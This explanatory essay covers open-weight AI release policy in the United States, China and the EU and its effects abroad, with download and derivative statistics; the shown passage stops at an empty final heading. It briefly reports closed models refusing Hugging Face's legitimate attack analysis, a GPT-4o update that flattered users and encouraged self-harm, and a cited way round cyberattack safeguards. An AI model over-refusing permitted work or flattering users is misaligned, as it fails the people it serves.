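# Open-weight AI models across borders: the effects abroad of national release policy, and who answers for them

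## What open weights, release policy and externalities are

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In 2024 Google, a US company, published such a model, Gemma 2. AI Singapore, a national research programme, took the version with 9 billion parameters, trained it further on 200 billion tokens (fragments of words) of Southeast Asian text, and published the result as SEA-LION v3. GoTo, the Indonesian company that runs the Gojek ride-hailing service and the GoPay payment app, then built a family of models called Sahabat-AI on SEA-LION and used it in Dira, a voice assistant that takes commands in local languages. This account comes from Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, a favourable description of the publisher's own model. Its figure of 38 million monthly GoPay users is the number of people with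 access to Dira, not the number who use it.

A national release policy consists of the laws, controls, subsidies and signals by which a government permits, encourages or limits the publication of model weights. The American rules that left Google free to publish Gemma are part of such a policy, and the United States is the releasing country because the publisher has its headquarters there. SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI are derivative models, which are made by further training a published model. Indonesians had no part in the American rules, though in this case foreigners seem to have gained from them. But the same freedom lets a fraudster in another country download the same file and use it against people who also had no part in those rules.

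### Weights, and what a publisher gives up

Weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, using a very large body of text, until the model gives useful output. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines them as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a file of about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model.

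Most people use AI through hosted access. They type into ChatGPT or Claude, or their software sends a request through an API (an interface for programs), and the company runs the model on its servers and sends back only the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to weights that anyone may download and, at the far end, weights released with training data and code and no restriction on use. A model with open weights is therefore less open than an open-source one. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models without the training code and under a restrictive licence. The difference is often small for a user in another country, because the weights are enough to run a model or train it further.

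*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties that set downloadable models apart: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw access and no way to monitor use. Three properties matter most for effects across borders.

Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model, according to Bengio and colleagues, but others can download a copy for almost nothing. Adapting the copy is cheap too. Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, reported that GoTo built a new 27-billion-parameter model on Google's Gemma 3 with five days of training on 64 Nvidia processors and three more days of refinement. The five days come to 7,680 processor-hours, which would cost under $80,000 even at ten dollars an hour, a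 deliberately high guess. That excludes staff and the work of gathering Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak text. Running a model also costs money, and a poor user may lack the hardware, but that barrier has been falling. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* describes a 32-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

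Once a model's weights are published, no one can recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. But it does little to stop a motivated person who has a copy or knows someone who does. The publisher can release a repaired version, but it can't make anyone install it.

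The third thing a publisher loses is the ability to see how its model is used. A company that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse and close accounts, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that it can do none of this with downloaded copies. When Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, launched a Sahabat-AI chat service with GoTo in June 2025, it said that all the data and processors behind the service would stay in Indonesia or on users' own servers, as Lim (2025) reported in *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’*. A service set up this way sends nothing back to the publisher of the underlying model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some indirect sources of evidence, including hidden marks in a model's output, fingerprints that link a derivative to its source, checks on publicly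 hosted derivatives, and inference from abuse seen on similar hosted models, but concedes that indirect monitoring does not close the gap.

Reports of use abroad therefore need careful reading. Thian writes in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that SEA-LION has enabled migrant workers in Thailand to resolve legal disputes. In AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*, an account of a summit the year before, a consultant to UN Women describes what looks like the same project as a proof of concept not yet deployed. It may have been deployed in the months between, and the provider of a hosted service could check its logs to find out.

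A publisher's safety work may also be lost when developers abroad adapt its model. GoTo and AI Singapore also made a Sahabat-AI model from Meta's Llama 3. On its model page, *Llama3 8B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 Instruct*, they state that they have not aligned it for safety, tell developers and users to do their own safety training, and disclaim liability. The lack of safety alignment does not make the model dangerous, but it does mean that Meta's decisions about safeguards no longer determine how a model descended from Llama behaves in Jakarta.

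Governments, like companies, lose these controls when weights are released. Washington could order an American firm to end hosted access for a particular country, and the firm could comply quickly, but the order would not affect weights already downloaded there. A government can still influence the next release, so what it considers beforehand matters a great deal.

### Externalities

Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, observed in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that a person's private return from an activity can differ from society's return. For example, sparks from railway engines burn the woods beside the line. If the railway does not pay for the damage, it will run more trains or fit fewer spark guards than it would if it owned the woods. Pigou saw the opposite problem in scientific research, where too little is done because other people use discoveries without paying the discoverer.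 He proposed taxing activities that harm others and subsidising those that benefit them.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a decision and whose interests the decision-makers did not take into account. It is negative when those people lose and positive when they gain. GoTo's gain from Gemma is mostly a positive externality, even though GoTo chose to download the model. In an ordinary sale, the customer pays for the gain and the seller takes that payment into account. A free download brings the publisher no payment, so most of the user's gain plays no part in the decision to publish. Any benefit the publisher does receive, such as a better reputation or more sales of cloud services, counts among the effects at home.

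Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that preventing harm to one party means harming another. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor in the consulting room next door. Silencing the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, so a court has to choose which harm to allow. Coase argued that if the law is clear about who holds which right, and bargaining costs nothing, the two will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them holds the right, though the right decides who pays whom. For model weights, the bargaining costs are enormous. A company and its government would have to bargain with everyone in the world who might gain or lose, most of whom cannot yet know that they will. There is also no world treasury to levy Pigou's tax. Coase's first point still applies. Withholding a model spares the fraudster's victims but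 deprives the Indonesian developer, so a restrictive policy has effects abroad just as a permissive one does.

Suppose a free Chinese model forces an American provider to cut its charges by $5 million a year (an invented figure). The provider loses $5 million and its existing customers gain $5 million. Money has changed hands, whereas the railway's sparks destroy trees. Economists call this kind of price effect a pecuniary externality and, in a competitive market, leave it out of the total of the world's gains and losses. It can still matter a great deal to a single country if the provider is at home and the customers are abroad, which helps explain why governments take such an interest in foreign models. In practice, the gains and losses also don't cancel perfectly. If the lost revenue would have paid for research that others could use, losing that research is a real loss.

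### The home balance and the world's

Now let the decision-maker be a state. Write Bh for the benefits of a release at home and Ch for its costs at home, Bf for the benefits to foreigners and Cf for the costs to them. A state that looks only to its own people asks whether Bh − Ch is above zero. For the world as a whole the sum is

(Bh − Ch) + (Bf − Cf).

Two invented examples show how far apart the answers can be. The units are arbitrary, and no actual release lies behind the numbers.

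Suppose a country with a strong AI industry is deciding whether to allow an open-weight release. The release would bring the country's firms and researchers benefits of 10 and cause its citizens harm of 4 through fraud and cyberattacks. Abroad, it would bring benefits of 15 and harm of 30, perhaps because many foreign hospitals and banks have weaker defences. The government counts only the domestic effects, a net gain of 6, and allows the release. Foreigners are 15 worse off on balance, so the world as a whole is 9 worse off.

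In a different country, release would bring benefits of only 4 at home, since few local firms could use the model, and costs of 6. Abroad, the benefits would be 20 and the costs 5. The government considers only the domestic loss of 2 and withholds the model, although release would have made foreigners 15 better off, for a net gain of 13 worldwide.

A state can therefore release too much or too little. The theory can't establish which mistake is more common, because that depends on the actual sizes of Bf and Cf. The state's choice is wrong for the world as a whole only when the net effect abroad has the opposite sign to the net effect at home and is larger in size. A release with a net benefit of 6 at home and a net harm of 5 abroad still leaves the world 1 better off. Proof that foreigners suffered therefore does not by itself show that the release was a mistake. They may well still have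 a complaint, because the sum lets one person's gain cancel another's loss and nobody has compensated them.

Real governments do not do this arithmetic, and they are seldom wholly indifferent to foreigners. They value influence, and foreign users of a country's models bring some. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues for openness largely for this reason. It treats wide adoption abroad as a gain for American companies and gives little separate weight to what the adopters gain or suffer. It is a think-tank commentary, not a statement of policy, but its reasoning would appeal to a government because it moves part of the foreign effect into Bh and leaves Cf unchanged.

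### From Llama to Qwen

The question became practical in 2023. In February, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had put the files on a public file-sharing network, which showed early on how hard it is to recall weights. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for general download and allowed most commercial use. Developers abroad built on the series. Gomes, in *Indonesia Tech Leaders Team With NVIDIA and Partners to Launch Nation’s AI*, describes a version of Llama 3 tuned for Indonesian and meant to answer citizens' questions about identity cards and taxes.

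In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model, on several benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues note that by August 2025 a model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the top open-weight entry on Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking. That same month, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open weights since 2019. Chinese developers have led among open models since about then. A year later, Brookings urged American firms to build open models that match the best Chinese ones.

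Singapore's national AI programme has built its SEA-LION models on open models from several countries as they became available. Thian counted versions based on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus, so TechNode's earlier *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) overstated the shift by presenting one new version as a change of sides. AI Singapore released *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, also built on an Alibaba model, in May 2026, and GoTo chose a Google model in October. American users also draw on Chinese releases. After an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face found that closed American models refused much of the work needed to analyse the attack, so it used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version compressed by Nvidia.

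A government's policy leads to any of these results only through several steps. The government permits, encourages or restricts publication, a company publishes a model, and people in other countries download, adapt and host it. Some of what they do with it helps people and some of it harms them. Any step may fail to happen, since a company may ignore encouragement and a published model may find no users. Even when every step happens, the resulting harm or benefit is not the same as the policy's effect, because some users would have found another model and other governments may have changed their own rules in response. How much credit or blame the releasing country deserves depends on both of these factors.

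## How far governments decide which models are released

A government can stop a company from releasing a model by forbidding it before the files are published. Causing a release is harder, because someone has to train the model and then want to give it away. Governments have tried both, and their measures fall on a rough scale.

| Degree of involvement | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
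| Silence | Makes no rule about weights | United States before January 2025 |
| Express permission | Exempts publication from licensing by name | US export rule, January 2025 |
| Encouragement | Calls publication desirable and eases the way | US AI Action Plan, July 2025; Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech, July 2026 |
| Funding | Pays for models that it expects the developers to publish | Singapore's SEA-LION; local programmes in China |
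| Licensing | Requires approval before a technology leaves the country | China's draft export catalogue, October 2026 (restricted list) |
| Prohibition | Forbids the technology to leave | The same draft (prohibited list) |

A country can have several policies towards open models at once. China praises them, subsidises the companies that make them and has proposed licences for some models. Government policy most affects whether a model is released when the state pays for the model itself. Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, which would probably not exist without that money. Lawfare reported that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen, in June 2026. But the most widely used open-weight models come from companies, and the government's influence on those releases is harder to measure.

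### The United States

At first, the US government set almost no rules on which models could be released. In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. It also recommended that the government encourage audits of certain closed models, and require them where it had the authority, because the abilities of closed models are a good guide to what open models will later be able to do.

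The first rule on weights came on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, added the weights of certain closed models to the list of items that need a licence. The rule was meant to make it harder for US adversaries to develop advanced models, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, puts xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵. The threshold would have fallen between these two, the most heavily trained American and Chinese models of 2025.

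The AI Diffusion rule required no licence for published weights, whatever the model's size, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). In its announcement, BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The word "currently" left BIS free to change its mind. An American company would still have needed a licence to send the weights of its best closed model to China, which was the main case the rule was for, so the essay goes a little far in calling the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions.

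Two details would have made publication more attractive. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, so whenever a developer in any country published a stronger model, more closed models would have become exempt. The rule also covered models that foreigners trained on American chips, unless they published the weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that this gave other countries an incentive to turn to open models to avoid the control.

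Nobody saw either effect in practice, because the Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and BIS promised a replacement. The withdrawal removed the new control on closed weights. It changed nothing for published weights, because American export law already exempts technology that anyone may obtain and pass on.

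In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House went from permitting open models to encouraging them, though it said the choice between open and closed belongs to the developer. It argued that open models have geostrategic value because they could become worldwide standards in business and research. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and a drive to help small firms adopt open models. In September 2026, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Neither the plan nor the bill obliges a company to publish anything.

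The US government has been much firmer with closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, an American developer, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Commerce cited a possible way round the safeguards that keep the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Lawfare described the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

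*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why the legal basis for Commerce's letter was weak. American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner as an export. But a person who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights, and BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as release. It had also classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national. The essay notes that handing over the weights probably would be a release.

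So the US government stretched its authority to restrict two Anthropic models whose weights were unavailable to foreigners, while leaving openly downloadable models alone. The two models were among the most capable in the world, and a single letter was enough to take them offline, whereas no letter can withdraw a published model. The difference in treatment therefore need not mean that officials thought published models safer. MacCarthy (2026), in the opinion article *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models too, partly because of a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and a new association of small technology firms. MacCarthy objects that publishing a model does not reduce its risks. The review's terms were still secret two months later, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open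 Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things that outsiders did not know.

### Control after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam, a lawyer writing on export controls, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if they act at the right chokepoints, meaning the places that many users have to pass through and where the law can reach somebody. The services and equipment around the model file look more promising as chokepoints than the file itself.

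MacCarthy points to two such services: download platforms such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out machines to run models. An American ban would reach both. Chips are another possible point of control. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. The United States already restricts exports of the best chips to China.

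Each of these measures works best against large users of large models. A company that wants to serve a million customers with a banned model needs a data centre, which authorities can easily find. A fraudster running a 32-billion-parameter model on a laptop needs neither a cloud account nor a restricted chip. MacCarthy also concedes that American law cannot easily reach hosts and customers abroad, and wants an agreement with China for that reason. Chip restrictions also deny chips to foreign hospitals, not only to foreign hackers.

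Governments can still act most reliably by regulating developers before they release a model. The American government faces a constitutional difficulty in doing so that China's doesn't. If model weights are speech, requiring developers to seek permission before publishing them would be a prior restraint, which American courts seldom allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections however the courts rule.

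### China

Chinese officials praised openness before the current models existed. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a national AI plan of 2017, when it meant shared software in general. In July 2025 the government issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai that called for cross-border open-source communities and accompanying safety rules. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, launched AI+, a national programme to spread the use of AI across the economy. Luong reports that the local governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI, and that those of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half.

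President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks the leadership wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them, and disagrees with some observers who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks. The second of Xi's four views on AI was a call for risk awareness, security and controllability, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese law on generative AI also puts equal emphasis on development and security.

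The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. It did not stop the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Webster infers that officials did not regard those releases as an unacceptable risk. That inference holds only if officials considered the question beforehand. They evidently had by the summer of 2026, because Reuters reported in July that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models. Officials may have allowed earlier releases, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, simply because they were not paying attention.

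In August, Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger for the Communist Party to act against open models than dissidents' use of them, which many people expect to be the trigger. Webster reasoned that the police can trace most people who try to reach a large audience online in China, and that a dissident could hardly run a top model unnoticed. Two months later, the Commerce Ministry proposed new export controls, which it said were meant partly to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself.

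The proposal, dated 16 October 2026, is a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or requires permission. It adds 23 AI technologies. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, the prohibited list would include the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. An industry researcher quoted in the article summarised the scheme as prohibiting the export of "core" large models and restricting that of "important" ones. Its effect would depend heavily on which models officials placed in each category.

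The ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that technology already in the public domain through open-source release would fall outside the controls. The catalogue would therefore not cover Kimi K3. But publishing a new model would send it abroad, so if the model contains restricted technology, its developer may well need a licence first, even if a simplified one. On that reading, officials would gain a formal veto before publication, the only point at which a veto works. If publication instead exempts a model from the catalogue, as it does under American export law, little would change.

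The draft does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, which the Commerce Department restricted in June. Foreigners could keep using a restricted Chinese model on its developer's servers, but the developer could not freely send them its weights. Restricting weights before hosted access is the more logical order for a government worried about misuse, because it can still cut off a hosted service later. It also suits Chinese companies that sell hosted access.

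Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. The list was a proposal on which the ministry took comments until 15 November, so the final version may differ.

### The European Union

The European Union imposes duties on companies that release models but does not require them to get permission, an approach somewhere between express permission and licensing. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it for regulators and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open models from the documentation duty but not the other two. To qualify, a publisher must make public the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences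 with special terms for companies above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence has such a term for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so a model with open weights can still fail to qualify.

The exemption also excludes models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of January 2025. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The publisher of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model against attack, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Some of these duties fit open weights badly. Protecting weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them, and a publisher learns of incidents on other people's machines only if someone reports them.

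The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though publishers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a publisher to withdraw or recall a model, which would end official distribution in Europe but would not remove existing copies.

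The EU's AI Act covers publishers from any country that supply the EU market, so Alibaba and Meta must comply with it just as Paris-based Mistral must. But they only have to assess risks at EU level, so a model that mainly endangered people in Lagos or Dhaka would pose no systemic risk as the Act defines it. A publisher can also exclude Europeans through its licence. Meta did this with the versions of Llama 3.2 that accept images, whose licence grants no rights to people and companies based in the EU. The files were as easy to copy as any others, so the exclusion depended on users respecting the licence.

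### Why companies publish, and why they stop

American law does not explain why OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and published gpt-oss in 2025, since it allowed the company to publish all three. The White House's Action Plan probably did not prompt the release of gpt-oss two weeks later, because OpenAI had announced its intention in March. Meta published Llama when the government had said little about open models, then kept its Muse Spark model closed when the government was urging openness. Meta promised to publish a later version of Muse Spark, but had not done so by early September 2026. At that time, *Open Weight Models* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, found that 51 per cent of the 96 models the firm tracks were open in some fashion. RedMonk could see no clear trend.

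Chinese companies also differ from one another. Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on Kimi K3 than on K2, while Alibaba, according to RedMonk, made its licensing less restrictive. Alibaba then launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. The company appears to be following a product strategy of publishing most of its models and selling the best one. It had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025, before the talks that Reuters reported in July 2026 and the draft that October gave reason to suspect official pressure. When Qwen3-Max came out, officials were still praising open source and had proposed no controls like those in the draft.

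Companies publish their models mostly for ordinary reasons. For a little-known firm, a free model is publicity. Webster writes that DeepSeek's sudden fame showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release can attract investors and staff. A Chinese company that is short of chips also has trouble serving many users while it trains its next model, and publishing the model lets users run it on their own machines. American chip controls, which were meant to hold Chinese AI back, have therefore probably made it more open. Giving a model away also loses a company less revenue in China, where customers are less willing to pay for software, as Luong notes.

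Some companies release open-weight models, or want others to, because they sell products or services that people need to use the models. In an open letter of August 2026, Microsoft (2026) and other firms praised open weights for creating competition among model developers and across cloud services, chips and applications. Microsoft rents out cloud computers and would gain if the models that run on them were free. Nvidia sells the chips that the models run on. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees China's free models as part of the same plan to give away the weights, sell what surrounds them and profit from customers' dependence.

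Free weights also hurt rivals that charge. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a composite index of ability, but by Luong's figures a million tokens cost $1.20 from Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 from GPT-5.2. When the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. A company that is behind loses little by releasing its weights and may take customers from the leader, which has a good deal to lose by doing the same. Together, these motives should lead firms to open their models when they need attention and close the best ones when they can charge for them, which is roughly what Meta and Alibaba have done.

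### Is Chinese openness a state strategy?

In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reject such a commercial explanation. They argue that Beijing deliberately uses policy and money to support the free release of weights so that other countries come to depend on Chinese technology, and that Chinese developers have begun to profit from this. They compare it with Huawei, whose cheap telecom equipment spread through rural American networks before Congress paid to have it removed.

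The committees cite State Council instructions to build up Chinese open-source AI so that it has influence abroad. They also cite researchers at a state academy, who say the approach joins "low-cost technology exports" to "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that leading developers run heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

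The State Council's instruction is the best of this evidence. It shows that the government wants Chinese open models to spread abroad, but not that companies publish because of it. The academy researchers were describing a policy, and it is unclear whether anyone in power had asked them to. The subsidies show that the state keeps some developers in business, but cheap electricity helps a closed developer as much as an open one. Only money that depends on publication would favour openness itself. The local open-source programmes come closest to this, but they offer millions of dollars, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to train.

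The committees' sources also support their account of why Americans adopt Chinese models better than their account of what officials in Beijing intend. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees took briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Those companies know why Americans adopt the models, which the committees attribute to price, customisation and performance. They are less likely to know Beijing's intentions. Classified briefings may fill that gap, but outsiders cannot assess them.

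Luong's figures, which come from the research group Epoch AI, allow a rough check on what state support has achieved. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of Chinese open models rose more than tenfold, from 32 to 337, while the American number rose less than threefold, from 213 to 622. Luong says the Chinese growth corresponds with state funding and policy support. But China's growth rate is high partly because it started with so few models. The United States added 409 open models in those years and China 305, so the country with less state support for openness published more. Better evidence that China differs is that its open models have outnumbered its closed ones since 2023, which has never happened in the United States. State encouragement could explain this, but so could the shortage of chips and the reluctance of Chinese customers to pay. Luong, who works for a commission that is wary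 of Beijing, leaves open whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity.

The committees' claim is also hard to disprove from what Chinese companies do, because both openness and closure can count as evidence for it. The committees treat cheap, open releases as the first phase of the strategy and tighter licences as the second, and they cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access as a sign of the harm dependence could do. But a start-up with no government behind it could also give its product away to win users and then charge the largest of them.

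On the public evidence, the Chinese state permits, welcomes and partly pays for releases that companies also have their own reasons to make. Without the subsidies, some weaker developers would probably have failed, and there would be fewer Chinese models to download. DeepSeek and Moonshot would very likely have published even without official encouragement, but a prohibition would have stopped all of these developers. Evidence that officials pressed a company into publishing a model it wanted to keep closed would support the committees' stronger claim.

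## How widely Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models are used, and where

A release affects people in other countries only if some of them use the model. Nobody can count those people directly, because a downloaded copy need not send any data back to its publisher. Researchers instead count indirect evidence, such as requests for model files, new models that developers build on published ones, traffic through services that resell access, scientific papers and visits to chatbot websites. Most of these counts show which country a model came from, but far fewer show which country it went to.

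### Downloads

Hugging Face counts a download each time a computer requests a model's files, so the count can be far above or far below the number of users. An automatic test that fetches Qwen whenever a programmer changes some code can add hundreds of downloads. A bank that copies the model once and then serves a million customers from its own machines adds only one.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and sorts them by the region of the developer's headquarters. It excludes image generators and models that only index text. Its running totals begin in November 2023.

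| Developer's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of the Chinese total, and Meta's Llama models had 476 million, about two-thirds of the American total. Comparing the two countries therefore mostly means comparing Alibaba with Meta, which has released few open models since April 2025.

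China moved ahead, but the size of its lead is less certain. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data through July 2025, and at the end of that month Chinese models led by 23 million. They did not clean the data for later months, when the lead grew to more than 400 million. Automatic requests go mostly to small models, and Alibaba publishes many of those, so the uncleaned data probably overstate Qwen's share.

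Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a Hugging Face report that gave Qwen more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen's figure is more than three times what Lambert and Brand's count of 154 million downloads in February would give over six months, about 920 million. Qwen's downloads may have grown that much, or Hugging Face may have included models that Lambert and Brand exclude, so the two figures should not be treated as one series.

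China's share of downloads also depends heavily on what the total includes. The share is 56 per cent in Lambert and Brand's figures and 41 per cent in Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, according to 龙's Chinese financial news article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an academic study of Hugging Face's internal logs, puts it at 17.1 per cent for models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for the United States.

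The academic study has the most careful method of the three. It counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, and only within a year of the model's creation. The one-year limit excludes repeated downloads of an old Meta model that software such as vLLM, a popular program for running models, uses for testing. But the study covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators, and its ranking of countries credits each download to whoever uploaded the file. Individuals with no known affiliation received 33.8 per cent of the downloads and international online groups 23.8 per cent. The largest single uploader was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for home computers, so downloads of its version of Qwen are not credited to China.

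The low Chinese share in that study is therefore compatible with the high one in *The ATOM Report*, and both sources put China ahead of the United States by the summer of 2025. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) reached a similar but more cautious judgement, that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" in ability and adoption. Nearly all download counts come from the same website, so these sources do not independently confirm one another.

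### Derivative models

Developers who publish a derivative model on Hugging Face can add a tag naming its parent model. Lambert and Brand counted these tags, excluding derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files merely converted to another format. The share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58 per cent to 4 per cent over roughly the same period, as developers abandoned the early models of the French company Mistral.

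Qwen had 69 per cent in February 2026, which leaves about 1 per cent for all other Chinese developers combined. DeepSeek's best-known models are too large for most people to train further, while Qwen comes in many small sizes. Llama's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and later fell to 11 per cent.

Derivatives are better evidence of deliberate use than downloads, because somebody had to choose a base model and train it. But counts of derivatives include only models that developers publish and label honestly, and they vary with the definition of a derivative. Alibaba's Qwen team claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in August 2026, according to Zhang. Hugging Face's autumn report, published more than three months later, counted just over 170,000, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Neither figure measures how many of the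 derivatives anyone uses.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

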